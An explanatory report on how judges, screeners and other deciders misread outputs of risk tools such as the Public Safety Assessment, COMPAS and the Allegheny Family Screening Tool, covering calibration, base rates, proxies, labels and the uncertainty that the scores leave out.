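# How people misread algorithmic outputs, and how this leads to unfair decisions

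## How a model's output becomes a person's decision

Courts, police forces, employers, banks and welfare offices use statistical models to help them judge people. These models compare facts about a person with the records of many other people and produce an output, which may be a score, a label such as "high risk", a recommendation or a list of candidates. A person, whom this report calls the decider, usually makes the final decision. The decider may be a judge setting bail, a recruiter with a stack of applications or a caseworker with a family's file. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, expect this to continue in high-risk settings, because people do not trust fully automated systems to be accurate and fair enough. Even a sound prediction can lead to a bad decision if the decider misunderstands what it means, does not know where the model tends to fail, or treats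 a rough estimate as a firm one.

Bail is a useful case because researchers have recorded each stage of it. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person may go home until the trial, and on what terms. In dozens of jurisdictions, the judge first sees scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scientists built with money from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures.

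### From an arrest to a bail decision

Suppose the police arrest a man of thirty for theft. He has another charge pending, an old conviction and a missed court date. The PSA uses nine facts about him, listed in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*: his age, whether the current charge is violent, and entries in his criminal record. Each fact adds points based on how strongly it was associated with the outcome in past data. The PSA converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. Say he gets a 4 for new arrest.

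The Public Safety Assessment leaves out a defendant's job, schooling and how settled his housing is. According to DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023), in *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, the designers excluded such facts to avoid bias against poorer people and people of colour. The tool also predicts arrest, which is only a proxy for crime. A proxy is a measurable outcome used in place of the one people care about. Buyl and De Bie note that where police watch one group more closely, arrest rates are no longer a fair measure of who offends.

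The data are also incomplete, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. DeMichele and colleagues tested the PSA on 6,437 jail bookings in Pierce County, Washington, from 2017 and 2018, before judges there used it. They had to exclude 2,326 people who stayed in jail until their cases ended. Their results therefore describe only the people judges released, who had lower scores on average than those who stayed in jail.

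Next, the judge sees the 4 but no probability. The PSA never calculates one for this particular man. The closest figure is the share of released people with the same score who had a new arrest, and that share varies from place to place. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2023) published a test of the same tool, under the same title and covering the same two years, for Thurston County, which borders Pierce County.

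| New-arrest score | New arrest, Pierce County | New arrest, Thurston County |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 6% |
| 2 | 25% | 7% |
| 3 | 28% | 13% |
| 4 | 36% | 22% |
| 5 | 39% | 26% |
| 6 | 45% | 30% |
| All released people | 29.3% | 16.5% |

Higher scores go with higher arrest rates in both counties, so the ranking is valid in each. But the top score in Thurston corresponds to an arrest rate between those for scores of 3 and 4 in Pierce. A judge who sees only the score cannot tell which county's rates apply.

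Local officials then decide what a score of 4 should lead to. In its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research asks each jurisdiction to draw up a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of release, from no conditions to frequent check-ins or electronic monitoring. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a fixed formula used in Dane County, Wisconsin. It combined the tool's three risk scores with other considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise. The same score can therefore lead to a monthly phone call in one county and cash bail in another, because a good part of the recommendation is local policy, even though it looks like a prediction.

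Cut-offs also hide how close a case was to the line. If Pierce County drew its line between scores of 3 and 4, it would separate people with a 28% rate of new arrest from people with a 36% rate, and the label would not show either rate. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* summarizes results from Harris County, Texas, where 10.2% of people with the violence flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 3.6% of people without it. The rate was almost three times as high among flagged people, but about nine in ten of them had no such arrest.

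The last step is the judge's decision. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes what judges in four Utah counties saw: the charges, a paragraph or two of sworn statement from the police, any record search the judge chose to run, and, for defendants picked at random, the PSA. There was no hearing, and no lawyer spoke. The PSA printout listed the nine inputs and the events behind them, so a careful judge could recover some of the information lost in the score.

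Even a careful judge could not learn the effect of cash bail from the score, because the score only estimates what happens if the judge releases the man without bail. Imai and colleagues separate four kinds of defendant: those who would avoid a new arrest either way, those whom cash bail would keep from a new arrest, those whom it would push into one, and those who would be arrested again either way. Bail makes sense on safety grounds only for the second kind, but two men who both score 4 can belong to different kinds.

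Judges often disagree with algorithmic recommendations, even when seeing them has some influence. In the Utah trial, which covered 9,855 cases, judges set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation of release in 46.1% of all cases where they saw the PSA, compared with 52.7% of all cases where they did not. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider literature and found that such aids had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The judge's decision also doesn't fully determine whether a defendant is jailed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* points out that some people pay their cash bail and go home, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked for them.

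### Calibration, base rate and false positive rate

Three statistical terms come up constantly in arguments about these tools, and the Pierce County figures are enough to explain them.

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted event happens. Of 100 people given a 30% chance of a new arrest, about 30 should be arrested again. A model can be calibrated for everyone together but not within a particular group, so researchers check both. DeMichele and colleagues found no significant difference between white people and people of colour at any new-arrest score. They used a strict significance threshold of one in a thousand, so they could have missed a modest difference.

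The base rate is how common an outcome is in the whole population. Without it, a probability is hard to judge. A 36% chance of a new arrest for the man with the score of 4 may sound alarming until one learns that the average for released defendants in Pierce County was about 29%.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. If Pierce County had flagged everyone who scored 4 or more, it would have flagged 988 of the 2,906 released people who had no new arrest, or 34%. If it had used the same model but set the cut-off at 5, the rate would have fallen to 13%, but the county would have missed 78% of the people who did have a new arrest, up from half.

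This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who turn out not to have the outcome, which is 62% when the line is at 4. Both figures have the same numerator, 988 people, but different denominators.

### When to follow the output

People can err by trusting an output too much or too little. Automation bias is following an automated output despite available information that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice when it would have improved the decision. Researchers hope for appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

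To measure this, experimenters need to know what a person would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possibilities. If someone starts out right and the advice is wrong, they can hold firm or give way, and giving way is over-reliance. If they start out wrong and the advice is right, they can change their mind, which is what the advice is for, or stick to their error. Where person and machine agree from the start, nobody can tell whether any reliance took place. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this into its definition of the level of reliance:

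γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H]

γ is the probability that the final decision, a, matches the AI's recommendation, y^AI, when y^AI differs from the human recommendation, y^H.

A high γ does not prove that decisions are good. Suppose a tool gives the right recommendation in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A person who follows every recommendation gets 80 cases right. A person who overrides 20 could get all 100 right if the overrides fall exactly on the tool's mistakes, or only 60 if they all fall on correct recommendations. Someone who picks the 20 overrides at random will get about 68 right.

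Persuading people to override the tool less often can raise the number of correct decisions, and this may be worth doing if the tool is accurate. But it does not make people better at spotting errors, and the most they can reach this way is the tool's own 80 correct decisions out of 100. If its 20 mistakes fall mainly on one group of people, deciders who always follow the tool will repeat all of them. This is why Raees and Papangelis object to using agreement with the AI as the yardstick.

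Bail does not fit this scheme well. The laboratory versions assume that each case has a known correct answer, but a bail case often has none, because a jailed defendant cannot prove the judge wrong. A 36% estimate was also not mistaken merely because this man had no new arrest, since 64 out of 100 people like him had none either. A set of such estimates, or a rule for acting on them, is much easier to judge than a single decision.

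### Where the bias comes in

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) identifies five sources of bias, using "bias" neutrally for any deviation from a statistical, moral or legal standard. Three arise in building the model: unrepresentative training data, the choice of which information the model uses, and the method of calculation. The other two, transfer context bias and interpretation bias, arise when somebody uses the model.

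Transfer context bias comes from using a model outside the setting it was meant for. Danks and London's example is a healthcare algorithm that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic with different patients and fewer resources. A similar problem arises in bail decisions. The guide to the matrix says that a jurisdiction new to the PSA does not know its own success rates, and suggests that officials consider the rates from the places where researchers developed and validated the tool. In those places, a score of 1 on both scales went with a success rate of roughly 90%. In Pierce County, 19% of people who scored 1 for new arrest were arrested again, and 23% of people who scored 1 for court attendance missed a date. Officials there who planned around the 90% figure would have been too optimistic. One could argue that the PSA's makers meant it for use across the country, in which case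 Pierce County is inside the intended setting and the fault lies in the original data. Danks and London admit that the distinction between these two problems is subtle.

Interpretation bias is a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs. It can occur even when the model is used in the setting it was designed for. The Utah judges, for example, need to know whether bail would make a difference, but the score gives the likely outcome without bail. If a judge treats the score as a measure of bail's effect, the decision rests on a misreading even if the score is perfectly accurate.

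Danks and London resist calling such a misreading user error because developers can rarely specify what an output means in every context. They imagine a monitoring system that assigns people a "surveillance value". This might be the probability that someone is doing something suspicious right now, their resemblance to past offenders, or just uncertainty about who they are. If nobody has specified which, the user can't look it up. Their paper is mainly about autonomous systems, where the "user" is often another piece of software, so blaming the user for carelessness would make little sense.

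The argument also applies to human decision-makers, though not equally to all of them. The guide to the matrix states that the PSA does not on its own direct a judge to release or detain anyone. It also warns that someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low. A judge who has read this and still treats the score as an instruction has made an ordinary mistake. But a judge who sees only a score of 4, without the local rate, lacks information that being more careful would not supply.

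### What counts as unfair

"Unfair" also needs a definition. Buyl and De Bie cite a survey that found 20 mathematical definitions of fairness for yes-or-no classification alone. For decisions that people make with a model's help, two kinds of unfairness matter most. In the first, people in the same position face different risks of a wrong decision because of their group. In the second, someone suffers a serious decision on grounds the output could not support. A court that jailed people on such grounds would wrong each of them, even if it did so at equal rates across groups.

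The first complaint can apply even to a well-calibrated tool. COMPAS, another American tool for predicting reoffending, was about equally calibrated for Black and white defendants, yet it had a far higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Buyl and De Bie explain that when base rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot equalise both measures. Whether a tool is judged fair therefore depends on which kind of error is measured.

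A biased model gives misleading outputs for some group, however carefully the decider reads them. But people can also read a sound model's output in a biased way, and correcting the model would not fix that. Buyl and De Bie describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which participants saw a risk assessment and then, on average, rated Black defendants' risk higher than the algorithm did and white defendants' risk lower.

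It is sometimes unclear whether an unfair decision stems from the model's design or from how someone reads its output. For example, a model may accurately predict arrests in a city where police arrest one group more readily than others for the same conduct. A judge who reads its output as a forecast of crime will treat that group too harshly. The fault may lie in the judge's reading, in the choice to predict arrests, or in both. Training the model on more arrests would not help, but telling the judge what it predicts might, provided the judge also knows about the difference in policing.

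## Misreading what a score means

A judge who knows exactly which event a tool predicts can still misread its score. COMPAS scores are easy to misread because they run from 1 to 10 and look like chances out of ten.

### A rank read as a probability

Northpointe (now Equivant) makes COMPAS and sells it to agencies that place and supervise offenders. Staff fill in a questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into a raw score. In the company's sample, raw scores for general reoffending ran from −2.84 to 1.87, which would mean nothing to a judge. The software therefore converts them into deciles, and the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains how. Northpointe ranked a comparison group of 7,381 offenders, which it calls the norm group, by raw score and cut the ranking into ten roughly equal parts. A new defendant gets the number of the part his raw score falls into, so a raw score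 of −0.5 gets a 4.

A score of 4 means that about 30% of the norm group looked less risky than this man and about 60% looked riskier. It does not mean that he has a 40% chance of reoffending, and nobody can work out his chance from the ranking alone. As with the Public Safety Assessment, the closest figure is the rearrest rate of people with the same score. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) measured this rate for the state's own version of the tool by tracking 16,303 people for two years after they started probation.

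| Decile | Label | Rearrested within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 9.1% |
| 2 | Low | 16.1% |
| 3 | Low | 19.1% |
| 4 | Low | 22.8% |
| 5 | Medium | 28.1% |
| 6 | Medium | 33.1% |
| 7 | Medium | 36.4% |
| 8 | High | 42.6% |
| 9 | High | 52.6% |
| 10 | High | 64.1% |
| Everyone | | 34.0% |

Someone who read the deciles as chances out of ten would be nearly right about a score of 1, but for a score of 8 they would expect a rate of 80% when the real rate was 42.6%. In New York, this mistake overstated the risk at every score, and most of all at 8 and above, the scores most likely to lead to someone losing their freedom.

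The New York rates may not hold elsewhere. The guide warns that deciles make sense only relative to the norm group, so if that group is very violent, a low score for violence need not mean a low risk. Agencies can choose among eight norm groups, four of men and four of women, and by default the software ranks women against women. Men reoffend more often on average, so a woman with an 8 is probably less likely to reoffend than a man with an 8. A judge could not see this difference by comparing their bar charts.

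An argument about what these scores mean reached Wisconsin's highest court in the case of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included three COMPAS risk scores, all high. The judge treated Loomis's place in a ranking as a fact about him, telling him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruling out probation partly because the tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

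Loomis appealed. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. According to *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report by the state's corrections department, the data came from New York, Michigan, Ohio, Georgia, Wyoming and California, with none from Wisconsin. The department also found that its offenders in the community scored lower than this norm group, while its prisoners scored higher. The same answers could therefore put a man in a higher decile if the state ranked him against other people on probation than if it ranked him against prisoners, though he would be exactly as likely to reoffend.

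In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ordered that future reports carry written cautions. Wisser (2019), in *Pandora's Algorithmic Black Box*, accuses the justices of "a clear misunderstanding of how COMPAS functions". Wisser argues that COMPAS bases its prediction on how people similar to the defendant behaved, so it cannot identify which of them will reoffend. Wisser adds that Northpointe had dropped its explanation of the score, including the example of the 4, from later editions of the guide. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked how the tool worked and got few answers, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

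Wisser's charge is only half right, because the majority did know that the score describes groups. It quoted the same sentence from Northpointe's guide that Wisser cites, and *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reads the ruling as allowing COMPAS only with an explicit caution about this. The opinion explains the numbers much less well. It describes each bar as a defendant's "level of risk on a scale of one to ten", and the prediction as a comparison with "a similar data group". But the score is a decile, which comes from ranking the defendant against the whole norm group, and most of those people may not resemble him at all.

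A judge who knows that a score is based on group data, as every statistical forecast is, still can't tell whether "high risk" means 20% or 90%. The majority also quoted the New York study's conclusion that the scale was accurate enough, but the rates for each decile would have been more useful to a sentencing judge. The confusion may not have harmed Loomis himself, since the judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this.

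### A proxy read as the thing itself

Call screeners at child-welfare hotlines must decide, sometimes from a single phone call, whether to send an investigator to a family. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they can look up hundreds of facts about the people involved. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that workers struggle to use so much information systematically on every call. The county therefore introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses this information into a score from 1 to 20.

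The county wants to know whether a child is in danger, but no database records that directly, so the tool's designers used records of what happened after a call. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the data as referrals to the hotline between September 2008 and April 2016, joined to files from child protection, mental health, and drug and alcohol services. The designers built one model to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home and another to predict whether somebody would refer the child again.

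New referrals and removals are both proxies for harm. A new referral needs only a worried or hostile caller. A family that neighbours and teachers watch closely will get more referrals than an equally troubled family that few people see, and abuse that nobody reports is recorded as a good outcome. Removal is probably a better sign of danger, since officials do not take children away lightly. But removal is also an official decision, so a model that predicts it is partly predicting officials' habits. A screener who reads a score of 18 as "somebody is probably hurting this child" is mistaking a prediction of referral or removal for a prediction of harm.

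Scores on the same scale can also represent the risk of different events in different places. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a county in Colorado that was introducing a related tool, again with scores from 1 to 20, based on the chance of removal from home within two years. A screener who moved there from Pittsburgh would recognize the scale and have no reason to suspect that its meaning had changed.

The Allegheny tool scored every child on a referral and displayed the highest score, so the number on the screen was not a score for one particular child. If a teacher phones about a six-year-old boy who scores 5, and his teenage sister scores 17, the screener sees 17. This also tends to give larger families higher scores. If all 20 scores were equally common and siblings' scores were unrelated, a single child would score 17 or more 20% of the time, while at least one of four children would do so 59%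 of the time. Real siblings share parents and much of their record, so the true effect is probably smaller, but in the same direction.

Showing the highest score in a household is reasonable. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection algorithm, also used that score in its analysis, because workers noticed it most and most of their decisions applied to every child in the household. When a screener is deciding whether to send someone to the house, the child who seems most at risk may well be the right one to consider. But a screener who assumes the score is about the child in the call is misreading it.

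Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed the agency's workers and observed how they made decisions. They found that workers knew the tool predicted something different from what they had to decide, and that this affected how much they relied on it. A screener has to judge whether a child is safe now, whereas the models predict outcomes months or years ahead.

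GroupLens' research summary *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who objected that a prison term ten years ago has "nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be true, but the old record may still help predict whether the authorities will remove a child next year. The worker is judging the family's present situation, while the model predicts a later removal. A screener who understands this difference can use the score as a prediction, without treating it as a second opinion on the call.

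The county's own description of the tool blurs the difference between predicting future maltreatment and detecting present maltreatment. In May 2024, when the tool was still in use, Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department of human services that runs the hotline, said it wanted screeners to miss fewer conditions that could contribute to future maltreatment, which is a reasonable use of a forecast. It also wanted fewer intrusive investigations where there was little likelihood "that maltreatment exists". But predictions of later calls and removals are only indirect evidence of present maltreatment. The department adds that screeners always keep their discretion. However, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that the guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores, so a screener who reads too much into a high score gets little encouragement to reconsider.

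### A label read as "likely"

Some decision-makers never see the score. In Kentucky in early 2011, a pretrial tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, but judges learned only whether the defendant was low, moderate or high risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists low risk as 0 to 5 points, moderate as 6 to 13, and high as 14 to 24. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, which was enough on its own to make a defendant "moderate" risk.

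COMPAS reports show labels and numbers together, which can confuse readers. In a sample report from Northpointe, the bars for reoffending sit under "Low", "Medium" and "High", while those for substance abuse sit under "Unlikely", "Probable" and "Highly Probable". According to the company's guide, a 5 for reoffending is medium, but a 5 for substance abuse is "highly probable", even though it places the person in the lower half of the norm group. The label could still be accurate if most offenders have a drink or drug problem, but a reader can't tell from the chart whether it is.

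People who see only the label "high risk" may overestimate the risk it represents. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on AI, suggests in *Requirement 4* that they might imagine categories of equal size covering the whole range of risk. On a five-level scale, the top level would then mean a risk above 80%. But at the top level of one such tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool, only 35% of defendants missed court or had a new arrest. Categories can also be unequal in size, as in Colorado's version of a pretrial tool, where the lowest covers 18 possible scores and the highest covers 32. These examples show how wrong the assumption would be, but not how many judges make it, and Partnership on AI calls for research on how users respond.

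*Forks Over Knives* (2020) cites a study in which judges in the Eastern District of New York attached different probabilities to legal standards of proof such as "beyond a reasonable doubt", even though judges use those phrases throughout their careers. They are likely to disagree more about "high risk", since one developer might apply it to everyone with a predicted probability between 50% and 99%, and another might use it for an outcome that rarely happens. *Forks Over Knives* mentions a failure-to-appear rate of 4.9%. At that rate, a defendant with three times the average risk would still appear in court about 85% of the time.

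*Forks Over Knives* also warns that replacing the words with percentile ranks, absolute rates or risk ratios may make judges' decisions less consistent. Two judges who both read "23%" can disagree about whether that is high.

A label can also work as an instruction. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants labelled low or moderate. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but judges had previously released only 32% of them without money bail. The economist Alex Albright, whose research McKay reports, compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law passed, lenient decisions rose by 50% for those just below the line and did not change for those just above it. The tool's predictions had not changed, so judges had no new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that judges could now share the blame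 with the legislature if a release went wrong. So if decisions change after a tool is introduced, that doesn't prove judges believed its predictions.

Even someone who knows how often a tool is right can misread a label by ignoring the base rate. Suppose a tool flags as "high risk" 60% of the people who will offend and 20% of the people who won't. In a town where the base rate is 10%, a group of 1,000 people includes 100 who will offend, and the tool flags 60 of them. It also flags 180 of the other 900. Of the 240 people flagged, 60 go on to offend, which is 25%. In a second town the base rate is 5%. There the tool flags 30 of the 50 who will offend and 190 of the 950 who won't, so only 30 of the 220 flagged people offend, or about 14%. For any base rate b, the calculation is:

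P(offends | flagged) = 0.6b / (0.6b + 0.2(1 − b))

With this tool, a flagged person is more likely than not to offend only if the base rate is above 25%. A judge who reads "high risk" as "likely to offend" is therefore wrong in both towns, and further off in the second. The same can happen with two groups in one town. Even if the tool flags 60% of the people who offend and 20% of those who don't in both groups, the judge will overestimate the danger more for the group that offends less.

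In New York's probation data, people convicted under traffic law, most of them for drunk driving, had a rearrest rate of 15.9%, compared with 40.9% for people convicted under the ordinary criminal law. The same formula scored both groups, and Lansing found that it substantially overestimated the risk for certain traffic offenders and for people from their mid-forties onwards. A probation officer who knew the statewide rearrest rate for a score of 8 would probably still have overestimated the risk for a fifty-year-old drunk driver with that score.

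Doctors make the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. Doctors asked for this figure have answered 80%. Counting people, as in the two towns, makes the problem easier, though it still takes some arithmetic.

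The paper also tested how people use base rates when an AI gives advice. Its 46 participants in Britain read an invented patient's symptoms and chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever. They then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The instructions gave the base rates in words, describing dengue as "very rare", with six locally acquired cases in Europe. Each person judged 60 patients with an AI trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 with an AI trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers chose the patients so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

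Before receiving any advice, participants answered "dengue" about five times for every eight times they answered "cold". The researchers took this as a sign that participants were not neglecting the base rate for dengue. That interpretation seems generous, since people almost never catch dengue in Europe. However, the patients in the balanced set were spread evenly over the three diseases, so anyone who trusted the stated base rates and always answered "cold" would have got most of them wrong.

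Advice from the balanced AI lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 21%, while advice from the dengue-heavy AI raised them by roughly 58%. In an analysis added after registering their plan, the researchers also found that the longer people used the dengue-heavy AI, the more often they chose dengue before seeing its advice. They picked up its bias even though they mostly resisted its suggestions. When they were wrong and this AI was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced AI.

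## Uncertainty that the output leaves out

Suppose a judge in Pierce County makes none of these mistakes and knows that 36% of released people with a score of 4 had a new arrest. That figure can still mislead her, because it would look just as exact if it came from a few badly recorded cases.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose someone has tossed one coin 10,000 times and got heads half the time, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be bent. A sensible person would put the chance of heads at 50% for both. For the first coin, the only doubt is how the next toss will land, and more practice tosses will not reduce it. For the second, the 50% is itself a guess, and a hundred tosses could change it a good deal. Statisticians call doubt about the toss aleatoric uncertainty and doubt about the coin epistemic uncertainty.

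A predicted probability estimates how likely an outcome is, but it doesn't show how much evidence supports the estimate. A defendant can get 50% because half of several thousand similar people were arrested again, or because the model has almost no information about people like him. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, doesn't distinguish these cases either when software calculates it from that probability alone.

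The line between chance and ignorance depends on what the observer knows. Whether a man turns up in court may look like chance to someone who has only the tool's nine facts about him, but much less so to someone who also knows that he has just lost his driving licence. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that researchers have no universally accepted definition of the two kinds of uncertainty. The rough distinction is still useful, because more data can reduce ignorance but not chance.

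Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trace the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge to five sources. The type of model may be too simple to capture the real pattern. The training method may bias the model's estimates in one direction. The training sample may be unrepresentative by chance. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and different choices would give a different model. Finally, the people the model assesses may differ from those in its training data.

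Some software tries to measure this ignorance by training several versions of a model and checking how far their predictions differ. This method misses errors that all the versions share, as Jiménez and colleagues showed on artificial data, where they knew the right answers. In one region the data contained almost no randomness, but the pattern was hard to learn, and a group of neural networks got it wrong in similar ways. The software therefore reported little ignorance and attributed the errors to chance. The test used neural networks that predict a quantity, and a points-based bail tool works differently. Even so, a low figure for "model uncertainty" can't rule out a mistake common to every version.

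### Small samples

Suppose one company's tool flags 20 people as likely to miss court, and 18 of them do. Another company's tool flags 2,000, and 1,800 of them do. Both companies can truthfully advertise that 90% of flagged people missed court.

Statisticians express the difference with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The interval is 89% to 91% for 1,800 out of 2,000, and roughly 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20. The tool with the small sample could easily have a true rate of 75%, and would then be wrong about flagged people two and a half times as often as its advertised rate implies.

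The Pierce County figure is fairly precise by this standard. About 950 released people there scored 4, so the interval around 36% runs from about 33% to 39%.

Even in a large dataset, a group's error rate can be very uncertain if few of its members had the outcome being predicted. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will die, and divided the patients by ethnicity, gender and type of insurance. Of 2,997 white patients, 304 died, and the model had flagged 74.7% of them, with an interval of about 70% to 79%. One subgroup of Black patients had only five deaths, though the subgroup itself was not small. If a model flags three of five deaths, the interval runs from 23% to 88%, so its true performance could be poor or very good.

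Small groups can also produce false alarms. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models for predicting deaths in intensive care across 158 groups of patients, using an index that combined the gap between the models' performance with each group's death rate. The index was highest for heart patients aged 80 and over, but that group was too small to support a firm conclusion. In the paper's simulations, the method reported differences too often when samples were small. An auditor who looks for the worst figure in a long table will often find a small group whose figure is bad by chance.

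Leaving out uncertainty affects minorities most because there are fewer of them in the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites earlier research in which fairness estimates for minority subgroups were extremely variable even in large datasets, and more so when researchers combined characteristics such as race and sex. A loan officer who sees "90%" for two applicants cannot tell that one figure is based on data from a hundred times as many similar people as the other.

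*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses lending using a hypothetical model that is calibrated overall but not within each group. Past discrimination may have left some applicants with thin or patchy credit records, so a model may give them probabilities that are too high or too low, and any measure of uncertainty calculated from those probabilities will be wrong too. Dyevre notes that very few validation studies of real court tools report calibration statistics.

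### People whose outcomes nobody observed

Selective labels cause uncertainty that a bigger sample cannot remove. Suppose judges release 60% of a group, and 20% of the released people have a new arrest, which is 12% of the whole group. Nobody knows what the other 40% would have done if released, so the group's true rate could be anywhere from 12%, if none of them would have had a new arrest, to 52%, if all of them would have.

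Now suppose judges release 80% of another group, and again 20% of the released people have a new arrest. The true rate for this group lies between 16% and 36%. In general, if judges release a share r of a group, and a share m of the released people have the outcome, then:

lowest possible rate = r × m

highest possible rate = r × m + (1 − r)

The gap between the two is 1 − r, the share of the group that judges detained, so the courts know least about the group they detain most often. Adding records on a million more people would not change the gap if judges kept releasing the same share of the group.

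In Pierce County, more than a third of the people booked stayed in jail until their cases ended. If judges had released everyone, the rate of new arrests could have been anywhere from 19% to 55%. A sampling interval of a few points around the published 29.3% does not include this uncertainty.

The extreme cases are unlikely, because judges presumably detain people who are riskier than average, though certainly not people who would all have been arrested again. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) narrows the range using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. New York assigns bail judges by rota, so judges who work in the same court at similar times see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others. The paper plots each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among the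 people that judge released. It then extends the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everybody.

Readers can compare the result with the range that the raw figures allow. The release and misconduct rates in the table come from *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), which covers the same city and years.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
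|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | 76% | 69% |
| Misconduct among those released | 27% | 34% |
| Possible rate if judges released everyone | 21% to 45% | 23% to 54% |
| Estimated rate if judges released everyone | 34.6% | 43.6% |

The range is seven points wider for Black defendants because judges detained more of them. Both estimates fall in the upper half of their range, well above the rates among released people. In the 2024 paper, a conventional model trained only on released people gave average predictions of 31% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants, so it probably understated the risk for both groups, and by more for Black defendants. (The arrests counted here are still only a proxy for crime.)

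The missing outcomes do more harm for some purposes than for others. In 2024, Arnold and colleagues found that correcting for them reduced the model's squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions fall from outcomes, by about 12.5%. But in the earlier paper the correction hardly changed the measured discrimination, though it could have changed it a great deal. At New York City's usual release rate, they estimated that a machine-learning tool would recommend release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A calculation using only released people gave a figure 1.2 points lower.

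The method's weakness is that it assumes the trend continues to a judge who releases everyone, whom nobody has observed. The New York data included 268 judges, many of them lenient, so the trend did not have to be extended far. A county with three judges could not use the method and would be left with nearly the full range.

### Changed conditions

Every estimate of this kind is based on past defendants. Koepke and Robinson (2018) argue in *Danger Ahead* that bail reform therefore creates "zombie predictions". The older system often left people to remember their own court dates, and reformers then introduced help such as text-message reminders and support services. If the help works, fewer people miss court, but the tool still gives the old, higher estimates. The reform would look riskier than it is, and judges might detain people who would have come to court with the new help.

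Suppose 20% of people with a certain score used to miss court, and reminders cut this to 15%. If reminders reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, the tool still ranks people correctly, and officials can fix the problem by publishing new rates. If reminders mainly help people who forget, and do little for people who are avoiding the court, the ranking changes as well. Two people with the same score would no longer carry the same risk, so the tool would need new weights.

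The argument is convincing about reminders, but it does not prove that old estimates are always too high. Reform can also lead judges to release people they would once have detained. The old data contain no outcomes for those people, so the tool could underestimate their risk. In Pierce County, the older rates were already too low for the lowest-scoring defendants.

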